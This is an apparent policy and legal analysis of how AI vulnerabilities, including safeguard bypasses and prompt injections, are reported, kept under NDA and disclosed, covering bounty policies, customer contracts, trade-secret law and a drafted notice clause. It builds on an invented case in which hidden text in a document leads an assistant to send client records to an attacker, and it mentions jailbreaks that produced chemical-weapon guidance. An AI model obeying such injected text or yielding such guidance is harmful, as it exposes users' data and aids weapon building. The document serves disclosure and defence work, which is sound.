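Anthropic and OpenAI are unusual in having any bypass programme. Piao and colleagues took their 264 vendors from product lists in nine AI categories published by Gartner, a market research firm. They included companies that build products with substantial AI capabilities and left out those that only put a chatbot on their website. They searched bounty platforms, the vendors' sites and security.txt, a standard file in which a website can give its reporting address. They found 168 documents and sorted them into 15 elements such as scope, rewards and safe harbour. Forty-eight vendors mentioned AI vulnerabilities, and the team coded those passages by theme. Two researchers independently coded a sample of 100 passages and agreed closely (Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, was 0.816).

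They sorted the vendors into three profiles:

| Profile | Vendors | What the group contains |
|---|---|---|
| Proactive | 46 | 9 that encourage AI reports and explain their rules, 29 that add AI to an existing policy, 8 that send AI reports to a separate, unpaid channel |
| Silent | 115 | 66 with their own policies and 49 on bounty platforms, none of which address AI |
| Restrictive | 103 | 96 with no channel for any report, 7 that refuse AI reports |

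The last group's name is a little misleading, because only seven of its members have decided against AI reports. The other 96 have no channel for reports of any kind. Many of those may be young companies that haven't set one up yet, and publishing an email address would be an easy improvement. A company whose policy doesn't mention AI may still fix AI vulnerabilities. Cursor, which makes a coding assistant, has no AI terms in its policy but has patched a prompt injection that let attackers run code.

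The study's percentages are based on small counts. The 27% that accepted jailbreaking were three policies out of 11. One policy accepted hallucination and six did not. Vendors were more evenly divided on harmful or insecure output, with 10 policies for and 12 against. Nine policies accepted unauthorised access to data, and none excluded it. Vendors therefore agree most readily on weaknesses they can describe as ordinary security breaches, and the attack in the invented case would count as one.

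Eight vendors said they made exclusions because of a lack of demonstrable impact, seven said the model was behaving as expected, five said finders could not reproduce the result reliably, and two said they could not patch the problem. Some of these are good reasons for not paying a bounty, but they are weaker reasons for not wanting to know about a weakness, since a vendor that cannot patch it may still need to warn its customers.

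Two-thirds of the policies that mentioned AI had a safe-harbour clause, against 18% of the others. Disclosure rules appeared in 56% of the policies that mentioned AI and 50% of the rest, so finders often cannot tell from the policy when they may publish. The study ends in August 2025, before OpenAI opened its Safety Bug Bounty, and it covers what vendors wrote, which may differ from how they treat people who report to them. It also had no access to the rules of ten private programmes, where NDAs are most likely.

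### Can a contract bury a report?

Schneier, in *Legal Restrictions on Vulnerability Disclosure*, points to a 2025 talk by the technology lawyer Kendra Albert, who argues that bounty contracts undo the bargain behind coordinated disclosure, in which researchers delay publication but do not give it up. In *Everything Old Is New Again*, Albert describes how, as paid bounties spread, some companies came to direct finders to a bounty platform and accept reports only from those who agree to confidentiality terms. These terms can forbid finders from ever sharing what they found. The company then has no deadline. It can fix the vulnerability, postpone the work or dismiss the finding, and the finder cannot tell anyone what it chose.

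Bruce Schneier, a security writer, wrote in 2007 that giving suppliers advance notice is a good idea "only as long as full disclosure is the threat". Albert says courts would not always enforce non-disclosure terms, but a finder would need a lawyer to know whether a particular term was enforceable. Albert wants platforms to ban compulsory non-disclosure altogether.

In a 2023 TechTarget article by Culafi, Katie Moussouris, who built Microsoft's first bug bounty program, called OpenAI's non-disclosure requirement "shortsighted". She said that the best researchers refuse to sign NDAs when payment isn't guaranteed, and that the public should hear about any problems OpenAI chose not to fix.

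The companies' policies suggest how they would reply. OpenAI says that silence before a fix protects its users, and it could point to the timeline it agrees with finders afterwards. It also argues in its bounty rules that model safety problems often need substantial research and are not separate bugs that it can fix directly. A fixed publication date could therefore reveal details of a weakness that can still be exploited. Anthropic could add that it supports publication in its public bounty and requires an NDA only in the programme on biological weapons, which is voluntary.

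There is a good case for keeping prompts and the model's answers secret. A prompt that reliably extracts weapon-making instructions stays dangerous for as long as any widely available model responds to it, and since attacks often work on more than one model, a fix by one developer may not make the prompt safe to publish. But this doesn't justify concealing that a universal bypass existed, or how long the developer took to fix it. That attacks carry over between models is also an argument against the NDAs, because other developers cannot block a technique if the finder isn't allowed to describe it to them. Barton-Cooper and Gleave say it is unclear whether either company's agreement allows a finder to do that.

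How voluntary the agreements are depends on the alternatives. A researcher who isn't accepted, or who won't sign, can still use the companies' public channels. Anthropic's public rules give an email address for bypasses, and OpenAI's give a form and extend the safe harbour to research on model behaviour. Barton-Cooper and Gleave therefore go too far when they say that such a researcher has nowhere safe to take a bypass that concerns weapons of mass destruction. But an address helps only if somebody answers. In October 2025, Barton-Cooper emailed SpaceXAI, then called xAI, with evidence that a universal bypass had produced step-by-step guidance on building a chemical weapon. He received only an automated reply.

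He had signed no NDA in that case, so he was free to publish. But publishing a working bypass could have helped someone build the weapon, and a company that knows the finder will act responsibly also knows he won't carry out a threat to publish. Schneier's reasoning works for a flaw in a web browser, where publication does limited harm and embarrasses the supplier into fixing it. For the most dangerous bypasses, a responsible finder can put pressure on the company only by going to someone else, such as a coordinator or a public authority, and an NDA without an exception for them prevents that.

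OpenAI keeps more freedom for itself when it finds the vulnerability. In its policy on vulnerabilities in other companies' software, OpenAI says it "generally will not participate in Bug Bounty programs" and reserves the right to publish if a supplier fails to act. Few individual researchers could insist on similar terms from OpenAI.

Developers also rate the severity of the reports they receive, and secrecy can lower the rating. Anthropic has published a draft scale for cyber bypasses that adds up scores for how much a technique helps an attacker, how many tasks it works on, how easily someone can turn it into an attack and how easily attackers could discover it. A technique that a trusted reporter keeps confidential can score zero on discovery. That is defensible as a measure of current risk, but the lower rating may delay a fix. The draft partly corrects for this by letting Anthropic raise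 a rating when no fix is in sight. Anthropic would also need to revise the rating as soon as a second person reported the same technique.

### Terms that protect the finder

Several proposals would keep a period of confidentiality while making it harder to misuse. *In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough* (Longpre et al., 2025) covers AI flaws of all kinds, including those that need no attacker. It proposes a standard report form, template wording that companies can use to protect researchers, and a central hub that would pass reports to everyone affected. Finders would have to avoid harming real users, respect privacy and give the company a chance to mitigate the flaw before they publish. The company would promise a safe harbour in return.

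HackerOne, which runs bounty programmes for other companies, helped to write the proposal. Its employees Cohen and Sherrets explain in *HackerOne Joins Call for Action on AI Third-Party Evaluation and Flaw Disclosure* that finders need the protection because terms of service often prohibit "reverse engineering" or "automatic data collection", and these bans, read broadly, cover the ordinary work of testing a model. They also recommend a "default to disclosure", which would require the company to justify a delay. HackerOne has a commercial interest in more reporting programmes, but the legal problem exists whoever runs them.

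How well a safe harbour protects a researcher depends on its wording. HackerOne offers its clients a separate one for AI research, which covers attempts to bypass a model's safeguards. Adopting it does not widen a programme's scope, so a company can promise not to sue someone for testing a bypass and still decline the report. HackerOne also advises companies not to decide alone whether research was in good faith, and not to withdraw protection afterwards. Anthropic's public rules do not follow the first part of this advice, because their safe harbour applies to researchers who acted in good faith "in our sole determination".

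Governments have published advice on the same questions. In July, the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, together with the NSA and Japanese, Dutch and British bodies, issued guidance for software makers and online services. CISA's *Establishing a Coordinated Vulnerability Disclosure Program to Work With Security Researchers* (2026) tells suppliers to avoid "blanket disclosure restrictions", and gives NDAs and silent fixes as examples. Suppliers that use an outside bounty platform should check that its rules don't prohibit coordinated disclosure either. The agencies recommend:

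- a public policy that anyone can use, with a wide scope and a list of prohibited actions
- a reply to the finder within a set time, such as two or three business days
- a time frame for the fix and for publication, which both sides can adjust
- advisories that customers can read without logging in

They also warn about embargoes that are long or have many participants. In their sample safe harbour, the supplier promises not to take legal action itself. The sample goes further than Anthropic's by also having the supplier promise to make its authorisation known if somebody else sues the researcher.

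The guidance is advisory and was written with software and online services in mind. It has no special terms for a dangerous prompt that still works on other models after a fix. UK AISI's *From bugs to bypasses* looks at that problem more directly. In it, the AI Security Institute and the UK's National Cyber Security Centre consider how far vulnerability disclosure can help with AI safeguards. According to Professional Security, they set out principles for Safeguard Bypass Bounty Programmes and Safeguard Bypass Disclosure Programmes, drawing on the institute's experience of judging a public competition to attack AI agents. Infosecurity Magazine's *UK NCSC Supports Public Disclosure for AI Safeguard Bypass Threats* adds that the two bodies thought the new bounties from OpenAI and Anthropic could be useful. British officials thus support paying for bypasses, but the later joint guidance, which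 the same cyber centre co-signed, advises against the kind of blanket NDA that comes with such payments.

Google has gone furthest in changing the default for its own products. It publishes reports that earn $10,000 or more itself, so nobody has to ask for permission. It waits 30 days after a fix and at least seven days after telling the researcher about the reward. Researchers can stay anonymous and suggest edits, for instance to remove personal details. Reports from special events or grants that may involve unreleased products are exempt.

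The weakness of this rule is that Google decides both how much a report is worth and when the vulnerability counts as fixed, so the rule doesn't cover reports that Google undervalues or never acts on. Barton-Cooper and Gleave also note that Google DeepMind excludes jailbreaks from its disclosure programme, and Google asks users to report them through feedback buttons in its products. Automatic publication therefore does little for the reports that Albert worries about, and probably nothing for safeguard bypasses. It does help researchers and rival developers learn from serious vulnerabilities that Google has already fixed.

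Barton-Cooper and Gleave propose a narrower NDA for the dangerous cases. It would cover full prompts and harmful outputs, but let finders describe their work in general terms after a fix or an agreed period. Finders could also notify governments and other affected developers. Barton-Cooper and Gleave want developers to publish their criteria for grading severity and allow appeals to an independent expert. The narrower NDA would keep most of the protection of current agreements and remove the part that mainly protects the company's reputation.

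### Terms for the invented case

The hidden text in the invented case is easy to copy, but it steals records and does not help anyone build a weapon. An open channel with a time limit would suit it better than an invitation-only programme. The developer could publish these terms before any report arrives:

| Term | Suggested rule |
|---|---|
| Scope | Any input that makes the assistant disclose data or act without permission, with no minimum success rate |
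| Testing | On accounts that the developer supplies, filled with invented client records |
| Safe harbour | Covers all good-faith testing; an outside expert settles disputes about good faith |
| Payment | Due when the developer confirms the vulnerability, whether or not the finder later publishes |
| Confidentiality | The finder keeps the working text private, but may tell a coordinator, a public authority and any other affected developer from day 0 |
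| Customer warnings | The developer may warn affected customers without the finder's consent, but leaves out the working text |
| Publication | A general account once all affected developers have a fix, and on day 90 at the latest; the working text 30 days after that |

The test accounts address a gap in any safe harbour. The developer can promise not to sue, but it cannot promise that its 400 customers won't, and a researcher who tried the attack on a live assistant might read a real client's records.

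The rule on customer warnings exists because confidentiality can also bind the company. OpenAI promises not to disclose a finder's report outside the company and "relevant partners", and it is unclear whether business customers count as partners. A developer with a similar clause might hesitate to write to the 30 exposed businesses on day 12, even though warning them is the most useful thing it could do.

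If the second developer finished its own fix by day 75, the researcher could publish a general account then and the hidden text on day 105. If it ignored the report, its customers would learn of the danger on day 90 while still exposed, which is a real drawback. But without that date, the second developer could delay everyone's warning by doing nothing. A developer that needs longer should have to persuade the finder or a coordinator to wait, rather than simply withhold permission.

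Good terms can still fail in practice, and the first sign is usually slow or missing replies. Other signs are that finders turn to social media or personal contacts inside the company because the official channel doesn't work, and that capable researchers decline to join. Barton-Cooper and Gleave found both of these among people who test safeguards, including one who said the subject closely matched their interests but thought an NDA was too much to ask. CISA suggests that suppliers track the number and quality of reports, measure their response times and ask researchers for feedback.

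Reports may fall because the product is safer or because finders have given up on the channel, and duplicates may rise only because more people are searching with the same AI tools. Several reports of one vulnerability that the developer has known about for months are more worrying, because attackers can presumably find it too. The most direct test for buried reports is to count the vulnerabilities that the developer confirmed more than 90 days ago and has neither fixed nor allowed anyone to publish. The developer could release that number every quarter without revealing anything about the vulnerabilities.

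## Checking what customer contracts forbid and require

The developer's rules for finders leave it free to warn customers, but its contracts with those customers have their own terms. Business contracts for AI services usually restrict what each side may tell outsiders and require notice of certain security problems. A company that doesn't want to discuss a vulnerability can cite the confidentiality clause, so what that clause covers matters.

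### Whose information is it?

Under a typical confidentiality clause, each side must keep secret the information it receives from the other, but not its own. Anthropic's *Commercial Terms of Service* define confidential information as anything that a party labels as confidential or that the other party would reasonably understand to be confidential. Everything the customer types in and everything the model returns is the customer's confidential information. OpenAI's Services Agreement for businesses defines the term in almost the same way.

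The developer in the invented case learned about the hidden text from the researcher, not from a customer, so a clause like these would not stop it from telling anyone about the weakness. The clause would matter if the developer later found the same text in a customer's logs. The logs belong to the customer, and the fact that somebody attacked the customer probably does too. The developer could still describe the attack from the researcher's report, but it could not name the customer or show anyone the document.

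When the developer warns the 30 businesses, they become the recipients under the confidentiality clause. The clause lets them pass the warning to employees and advisers who need it, but not to their own clients. A badly drafted warning can leave a business less able to warn others than if it had found the weakness through its own tests, because both companies exclude independently developed information from the clause.

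### Comparing the clauses

The table sets out the main terms. Anthropic's promise to report breaches comes from its *Data Processing Addendum* (2025), and OpenAI's comes from its own addendum (OpenAI, 2025), which took effect on 1 January 2026. The other OpenAI entries come from the May 2025 version of its Services Agreement. ConductAtlas (2026), a site that tracks changes to companies' terms, lists a newer version that also took effect on 1 January 2026. The May version can still apply to some customers because OpenAI's updates generally do not affect order forms that both sides had already signed.

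| Clause | Anthropic | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Who may receive confidential information | Employees, agents and advisers who need it and must keep it secret | Affiliates, employees, contractors and agents on similar terms |
| Disclosure required by law | Allowed; the recipient tells the other party, unless the law forbids it, and helps it to narrow the disclosure | Allowed; the recipient makes reasonable efforts to tell the other party first |
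| Supplier's notice to the customer | Within 48 hours of learning of a breach of personal data | "Without undue delay" after learning of a breach of personal data |
| Customer's notice to the supplier | A compromised account or an attack that may harm the service | Unauthorised access to the account or service |
| Supplier's use of customer data | Personal data only to provide or maintain the service, or as the law requires | To provide the service, obey the law, enforce policies and prevent abuse |
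| Testing | No reverse engineering | No reverse engineering or bypassing of safety mitigations |
| Publishing test results | No express ban | Governed by a separate policy |
| Public statements | No general ban; Anthropic may name the customer unless it opts out | Neither side may discuss the relationship publicly without written permission |

Google also requires customers to report unauthorised use promptly, in a contract for US government buyers.

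Neither Anthropic nor OpenAI promises in these documents to tell customers about a vulnerability. Their duty to notify customers starts when somebody has lost, altered or gained access to personal data. On day 12 nobody knows of a theft, so a developer with the same terms would have no contractual duty to warn the 30 businesses. The theft of a customer's pricing plans or source code would not trigger that duty either, unless the files contained personal data.

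A successful attack may not count. Anthropic's definition requires a breach of "Anthropic's security". If an assistant reads a malicious document and sends client records to a stranger, the supplier's servers may have worked as designed, and the supplier could argue that the customer chose to connect the records. OpenAI's definition refers to "a breach of security" without specifying whose, which gives the customer a better argument. A contract for AI agents should remove this doubt by covering any unauthorised disclosure the model makes.

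Customers can ask Anthropic for a summary of its latest penetration test, in which outside specialists try to break into its systems. They can also ask OpenAI for summary details of its tests, including whether it has resolved the problems found. These tests are annual and may not cover how a model responds to hidden text, so they don't replace a warning.

The limits on customer data still allow a developer to search its logs. Anthropic's addendum lists maintaining the "quality, security, and integrity" of the service among the purposes of processing, and OpenAI may use customer content to prevent abuse. A developer with either term could look for the hidden text in the 30 businesses' records, but it can search only the records it has kept. Anthropic's *Service Specific Terms* allow it to retain and review the inputs and outputs of models that it designates for this purpose, even if it had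 promised a customer not to store them. For other models sold through Amazon's and Google's cloud platforms, it has no technical access to what customers type or receive. A developer in that position would need the cloud company's help to find out who had been attacked, and perhaps to reach them.

A customer that tested the day-12 filter by trying to get past it could breach a ban on bypassing safety mitigations, even if it only wanted to know whether its own clients were safe. OpenAI's *Terms & policies* lists a vulnerability disclosure policy that protects good-faith finders, but the May 2025 agreement does not name that policy among the documents that form part of the contract. A careful customer would get written permission before testing.

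Customers also use contracts to control the testers they hire. Mindgard's *Coordinated Vulnerability Disclosure Policy* commits the company, which tests AI systems, to publishing the weaknesses it finds in other companies' products, but the policy excludes work for paying customers, which follows the customer's terms. If one of the 30 businesses had hired such a firm and the firm had found the hidden text, the business could have decided whether the second developer was told.

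### Why one contract can require and forbid notice

The two duties are compatible because they concern disclosure to different people. A confidentiality clause bars disclosure to outsiders, while a notice clause requires telling the other party, who needs the information to protect itself. A contract can therefore require a company to tell its customer about a leak and forbid it to tell a journalist the same thing.

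OpenAI's *Professional services security measures* (2026) require some disclosures and forbid others. A subcontractor that learns of a security incident must notify OpenAI within 24 hours and include any information OpenAI may need to inform its own customers. The subcontractor must not notify a customer, a regulator, the people whose data is involved or anyone else unless OpenAI tells it to or the law requires it. OpenAI controls the timing and content of any notice.

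There are sensible reasons for this. A subcontractor may see only part of an incident, and customers who receive two conflicting accounts may take the wrong precautions. But it also gives OpenAI sole control over a warning that others urgently need. If OpenAI is slow, a subcontractor that can see a customer's data leaking has to wait, find a law that obliges it to speak, or break its contract. A time limit would reduce this danger. For example, the contract could let the subcontractor warn an affected customer directly if OpenAI has not done so within 72 hours.

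### What AI companies ask of their own suppliers

Anthropic and OpenAI require more from their suppliers than they promise their customers. OpenAI's *Supplier Security Measures* (2025) require a supplier to report actual or suspected incidents within 48 hours. Under a clause on supply-chain risk, the supplier must also promptly report any vulnerability that could compromise its services or OpenAI's data. If the supplier runs an online service and cannot fix a serious vulnerability affecting that data within 60 days, it must tell OpenAI about its temporary protections and the remaining risk.

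That last duty covers almost exactly what the 30 businesses need to know about the filter. But OpenAI's own security promises to customers cover only a programme for fixing vulnerabilities promptly and notice of personal data breaches.

Anthropic's *Inbound Services Agreement* (2024) is less demanding. A contractor must correct or mitigate a material vulnerability in its safeguards within 90 days, and must tell Anthropic about the vulnerability only if the contractor misses the deadline. In the invented case, this wording would not require a warning, because the filter added on day 12 is a mitigation and even the redesign comes before day 90.

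A seller has some reason to promise less. A developer with many thousands of customers may receive reports of new prompt injections every week, and customers would soon stop reading the notices if it forwarded all of them. That is a reason to set a threshold, such as whether the customer can do something about the vulnerability. A buyer such as OpenAI can also insist on terms that a small business cannot, which explains why the terms differ but doesn't reduce the customer's need for a warning. OpenAI's supplier terms show that a company can ask for vulnerability notices in a standard contract, and its customers could reasonably ask for the same.

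### The Project Glasswing agreements

In 2026 Anthropic changed confidentiality terms that had become too restrictive. On 7 April it had announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model unusually skilled at finding and exploiting software flaws. It gave access only to selected organisations, including Amazon, Microsoft, Nvidia and Apple, so that they could use the model for defence under a programme called Project Glasswing.

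According to the news outlet CNA, the partners asked for confidentiality because they wanted assurances before sharing sensitive findings and worried that attackers would target them. Anthropic wrote protections into its agreements to supply the model. A spokesperson said there had never been a specific Glasswing NDA, but these protections may have limited what partners felt able to share much as an NDA would have.

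About five weeks after the announcement, Anthropic began telling partners that they could generally reveal their involvement. They could also share findings, best practices, tools and code from the programme at their own discretion. Anthropic said the recipients could include:

- security teams at other companies
- industry bodies
- regulators and government agencies
- the maintainers of open-source software
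- the media and the public

Partners must still follow responsible disclosure norms, so the change did not mean they could publish unpatched flaws immediately. Anthropic said it had adapted the terms as the programme matured so that important information could reach people outside it.

The findings were flaws in ordinary software that the model had helped to discover. ITPro's *Anthropic lets Glasswing partners publicly share Mythos flaws* confuses them with flaws in the model, saying that partners may now publish "any flaws spotted in the AI model", although it correctly says that Mythos found thousands of serious flaws in operating systems and browsers. A partner that discovers a way past Mythos's own safeguards has found an AI vulnerability, and would be unwise to rely on a permission meant for flaws in other software. Anthropic's general terms allow programmes with restricted access to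 carry extra conditions, so the partner would need to check for any.

Glasswing still shows that customers may want secrecy as much as suppliers do, and with good reason, since attackers could use a list of a company's unpatched flaws. But that reason applies mainly to the partner's own systems and to the time before a patch. If a partner finds a flaw in an open-source library that thousands of others use, keeping it within the programme protects the partner very little and leaves the others exposed. The original terms evidently did not separate these situations well enough, and Anthropic had to correct them after work had begun. Letting each partner decide what to share was a reasonable correction, provided that nobody passes on what another partner told it in confidence.

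### Contractual limits in the 2023 commitments

Governments have sometimes accepted private contracts as a limit on safety work. In the White House's *Voluntary AI Commitments* of September 2023, companies committed to red-teaming, in which testers attack a model to find its weaknesses. The document calls red-teaming essential, with the qualification that it be done "in a manner consistent with privacy laws, regulations and contractual obligations". The same wording applies to the forum where companies were to share information about risks, including attempts to get around safeguards.

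Some qualification was necessary because a voluntary promise to the government does not entitle a company to hand over a customer's files. But a company usually writes its own standard contract, whereas it cannot change privacy law. Under this wording, it could sign a broad confidentiality agreement and then cite it as a reason to share less. The commitments to reward outsiders who find vulnerabilities and to publish the results of adversarial testing do not contain this wording, although the companies could decide what was responsible to publish about dangerous capabilities. A better qualification would have protected customer data while requiring companies to keep their future contracts compatible with reporting.

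### How far contracts really block disclosure

Much of what outsiders need to know falls outside the confidentiality terms in customer contracts. A developer can usually describe its own product's weakness, the affected versions and the available protections without using anything a customer gave it. It has several lawful ways to disclose the rest.

Both Anthropic's and OpenAI's terms let a recipient of confidential information disclose what the law requires, and some statutes override contracts in any case. The exception in these terms would not cover a voluntary report to a coordinator or a security agency. Anthropic's terms also require the recipient to cooperate if the other party tries to prevent or narrow the disclosure, which could delay a report that has no fixed deadline.

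**Consent.** The developer can ask the business concerned for permission. One attacked customer can answer an email in a day, but collecting 30 permissions could take weeks, so consent is better written into the contract from the start. Suppliers can do this more easily than they may admit. Anthropic reserves the right to update its commercial terms with 30 days' notice, though not retroactively. In the invented case, a developer with that right could announce new terms on day 12 and have them in force on day 42, more than a month before the redesign. OpenAI's order forms would take longer to change if both sides had signed them. Still, a company that has cited its standard contract as an obstacle to sharing for several years has had enough time to change it.

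**Removing customer details.** A report to another developer rarely needs a customer's name or copies of its documents. The reporting developer can reproduce the attack on a test account filled with invented records and share that version. Deleting names from a real log is riskier, because the contents remain the customer's confidential information and a few details can identify the customer, for instance if only one hospital uses the connector. Where US privacy laws apply and a customer permits de-identified data, OpenAI's addendum requires safeguards against re-identification and requires anyone who receives the data to accept the same conditions.

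Another exception in OpenAI's agreement deserves wider use. If OpenAI suspends or terminates a customer for breaking its rules, it may share information about the abusive content when reasonably necessary to protect its services or a third party from harm. This covers an attacker with an account but not an innocent business that receives a malicious document, although the need to warn others is the same.

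**Courts.** Judges do not enforce every secrecy clause. Irish law governs Anthropic's and OpenAI's agreements with customers in the European Economic Area, Switzerland and the UK, and California law governs the rest. In *Cariveau v. Halferty* (2000), a California appeal court refused to enforce a settlement clause that stopped investors from reporting a securities broker to the industry's regulator. In *Lion Laboratories v Evans* (1984), the English Court of Appeal let a newspaper publish a manufacturer's internal documents about errors in its breath-testing devices, because false readings could lead to wrongful convictions. Irish courts can follow English decisions but do not have to.

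In 2003 a New York court also barred the software maker Network Associates from using a clause that forbade customers to publish reviews or benchmark results without its consent. The court objected that the wording could mislead customers about their rights, so the decision does not invalidate every such ban.

These cases suggest that a report to a regulator about a serious danger has a good chance of protection, while a public announcement of a minor weakness has a poor one. Few companies with nine weeks to act would want to rely on that prediction. Both suppliers send most disputes to private arbitration, which makes it harder to learn from earlier outcomes, and both allow a court order to stop a disclosure before it happens.

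The damages for a wrongful disclosure may be modest. Anthropic's terms limit most liability to the fees the customer paid in the previous 12 months. If each of the 30 businesses pays $2,000 a month, a developer with the same cap would owe each at most $24,000, or $720,000 in total. OpenAI's cap is similar but does not apply to wilful misconduct, which might include a deliberate breach of confidence. The same caps apply if the developer gives no warning. A business that lost its clients' records could recover no more than $24,000 under terms like Anthropic's, however large its loss, so the contract gives the developer little financial reason to send a warning that it isn't required to send.

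### Who hears about the invented case, and when

Suppose the developer confirms the researcher's report on day 5. It then searches the logs it holds and prepares the filter. A reasonable order of notice would be:

| When | Who | What they learn |
|---|---|---|
| Within 48 hours of any evidence of theft | The business that lost records | What happened in its account and which records are involved |
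| Day 12 | All 30 businesses with the connector, at the same time | Documents from outside can expose client records; the filter still misses some attacks; how to switch the connector off |
| From day 12 to day 75 | Any of the other 370 that asks for the connector | The same warning, before it gets access |
| Day 14 | Businesses that have not answered | The developer has suspended their connector |
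| Day 75 | All 400 | The redesign is finished and the connector is available again |

Whether the developer can suspend the connector on day 14 depends on the contract. Anthropic may suspend any part of its services if it reasonably believes there is a risk to them, while OpenAI has a narrower power to suspend services to prevent a security emergency. With a right like Anthropic's, the developer could protect a business whose security contact had left the company or missed the email. The business might go two months without a feature it relies on, so the developer should try to telephone first. A business that has read the warning and wants to keep the connector should be able to, as long as it deals properly with its own clients.

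Those clients are the difficult part. One of the 30 might be a payroll company that uses the assistant to serve 20 employers, whose staff records would be at risk. The payroll company would have received the warning in confidence, but its own contracts may require it to report security weaknesses to the employers immediately. It could then have to break one agreement to keep the other.

A deployer can also be responsible for its supplier's failures. The software company BRYTER offers its customers Claude under its *Addendum Claude*, and remains liable to them if Anthropic fails to meet its data protection obligations. BRYTER must also tell them about circumstances that affect whether their data can lawfully go to the US. Customers can switch Claude off at any time. Similar terms would suit the payroll company's clients, but a deployer can only pass on a warning that it has received and is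 allowed to share.

If every deployer forwarded the full warning and each of the 30 had 20 clients, 630 organisations would know. Assuming, as before, a 1% chance of a leak from each, a leak would be almost certain (99.8%). Even if only the six businesses expected to keep the connector on told their clients, 150 organisations would know and the chance of a leak would be 78%, well above the 44% at which silence became preferable in the earlier comparison.

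The solution is for the deployer to disclose less at each stage. A deployer that switches the connector off has stopped the attack, and can usually wait until day 75 to explain why, unless its contract or the law requires earlier notice. One that keeps the connector on should tell the clients whose records are exposed that there is a security weakness, that a full fix is due in about nine weeks, and that they can ask it to disconnect their records. The notice doesn't need to mention the documents or name the model's developer. It might still leak, but an attacker would learn much less from it than from a full account. If records have already been stolen, the affected clients need a fuller account at once, and the developer should consent to this in advance.

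### Wording for a clause that permits sharing

A customer agreement could cover all this in a page. In the following draft, "vulnerability information" means information about a weakness in the service that someone could use to cause harm. A lawyer would need to adapt the draft to the governing law.

1. The Supplier will notify the Customer within five working days of confirming a vulnerability that puts the Customer's data or service at risk, if the Customer can reduce that risk. The Supplier will notify the Customer of any unauthorised disclosure of its data, including one made by the model, within 48 hours of learning of it.
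2. The notice will describe the affected feature, the possible harm, the remaining risk and the steps available to the Customer. It may leave out working attack instructions. Giving notice is not an admission of fault.
3. The Customer may give its own clients the information they need to protect themselves, without attack instructions, and will ask them to keep it confidential.
4. Either party may share vulnerability information in confidence with another affected supplier, a recognised coordinator or a public authority, whether or not the law requires it.
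5. Before sharing under paragraph 4, a party will remove the other party's name, its inputs and outputs, and anything else that could identify it or an individual, unless the other party consents or the law requires their disclosure.
6. The duty to keep a notice confidential ends when the Supplier publishes an account of the vulnerability, or 90 days after the Supplier first received a report of it, whichever comes first. Attack instructions remain confidential for a further 30 days.
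7. This clause takes priority over any other confidentiality term between the parties.

With confirmation on day 5, the five working days end on day 12. If the supplier could wait for its filter before giving notice, customers would get no warning when no mitigation was available, which is when they most need to switch something off. The phrase "if the Customer can reduce that risk" keeps the other 370 businesses from receiving a notice they cannot use. The sentence about fault is adapted from a similar one on breach notices in Anthropic's data addendum. It should make the supplier's lawyers less reluctant to approve a quick warning.

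Customers may object most to paragraph 4, for the reason Glasswing's partners gave. Paragraph 5 partly addresses that concern by keeping customers' names and data out of the report. A customer with an unusual set-up could still be recognisable, and might ask for a day or two to check the text before it goes out. Customers should not get a veto, because one customer could then keep the warning from everyone else who runs the same assistant.

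## Separating trade secrets from what others need to know

The draft clause lets the developer leave working attack instructions out of its warnings. The developer may want to leave out much more, because explaining why the hidden text works could require revealing how the developer built the assistant. Companies often defend such omissions by calling the information a trade secret, but much of what a vulnerability report contains does not meet the legal test for one.

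### The legal tests in the US and the EU

The US Defend Trade Secrets Act of 2016 gives owners of trade secrets a federal right to sue. The United States Code's *§1839. Definitions* (2021) defines a trade secret as technical or business information that its owner has taken "reasonable measures" to keep secret. The information must also have independent economic value because people who could profit from it do not know it and cannot readily find it out by proper means.

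The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2016/943 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2016), usually called the Trade Secrets Directive, sets a similar test. The information must not be generally known or readily accessible to people who normally deal with that kind of information. It must have commercial value because it is secret, and the person who lawfully controls it must have taken reasonable steps to keep it secret.

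Neither law requires perfect secrecy. According to *Cyber Vulnerabilities as Trade Secrets* (Blond, 2024), US courts have no fixed checklist of measures and weigh the cost of extra protection against its benefit. An AI developer might limit which employees can see its training data and make outsiders sign confidentiality agreements. If it sent a detailed technical explanation to customers who had no duty to keep it confidential, it could lose protection for its contents.

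US law does not treat reverse engineering or independent discovery as "improper means". The Directive also permits independent discovery and the testing of products on the market, though a valid contract can restrict such testing. The researcher in the invented case found the hidden text through tests, so the developer would have little basis for a trade-secret claim. A tester who learned of it under an NDA would be in a weaker position, because disclosing a secret in breach of a duty of confidence is unlawful under both laws.

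### Exceptions for reporting wrongdoing

In 2016, Congress added an immunity in section 1833, which follows the United States Code's *§1832. Theft of trade secrets* (2023). It protects individuals from liability under federal and state trade-secret law if they disclose a secret in confidence to a government official or a lawyer, solely to report or investigate a suspected violation of law. It also covers disclosures in court documents filed under seal. Employers must mention the immunity in their confidentiality agreements with employees and contractors, or they cannot recover exemplary damages or legal fees from anyone they failed to tell.

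The immunity is less useful for vulnerabilities because of its condition about a violation of law. On day 12 the developer knows of no theft and may have no legal duty to tell anyone, so an engineer who sent the details to a cybersecurity agency might have no violation to report. The immunity does not cover disclosure to a coordinator outside government, a rival developer or a journalist. Its wording also covers only claims under trade-secret law, so the engineer might still face a claim for breach of contract.

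The European Union's exceptions are wider. Article 5 of the Directive protects people who reveal misconduct, wrongdoing or illegal activity to protect the general public interest, even if they don't reveal it to officials. Telling customers that an assistant is safe while knowing that it leaks their records might be misconduct, but an ordinary vulnerability is not. In *The Hacker's Aegis*, Bambauer and Day propose immunity from civil intellectual-property claims for researchers who follow responsible-disclosure rules. This would suit finders better because it would apply whether or not anyone has done wrong.

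The Department of Justice's *Protection Of Government Property*, an archived guide for prosecutors, describes a law that makes it a crime for federal employees to knowingly disclose trade secrets and other confidential government information. Public-records laws also commonly exempt trade secrets from release. A developer therefore has less commercial reason to withhold a technical explanation from an authority than from 30 customers.

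### Can the existence of a vulnerability be a trade secret?

Blond, then a law student, argues that an undiscovered security flaw can be a trade secret under the Uniform Trade Secrets Act, the model for most US state laws. The act covers any type of information, an undiscovered flaw is by definition not generally known, and the black market for such flaws suggests that they have value. Reasonable protection is the hardest element to prove, because a company that knows of a flaw and does nothing may look careless, while one that doesn't know of it will struggle to show that it protected it. Blond answers that general security measures may be enough, since nobody can find every flaw. She takes no position on the federal act and excludes breaches that have already happened.

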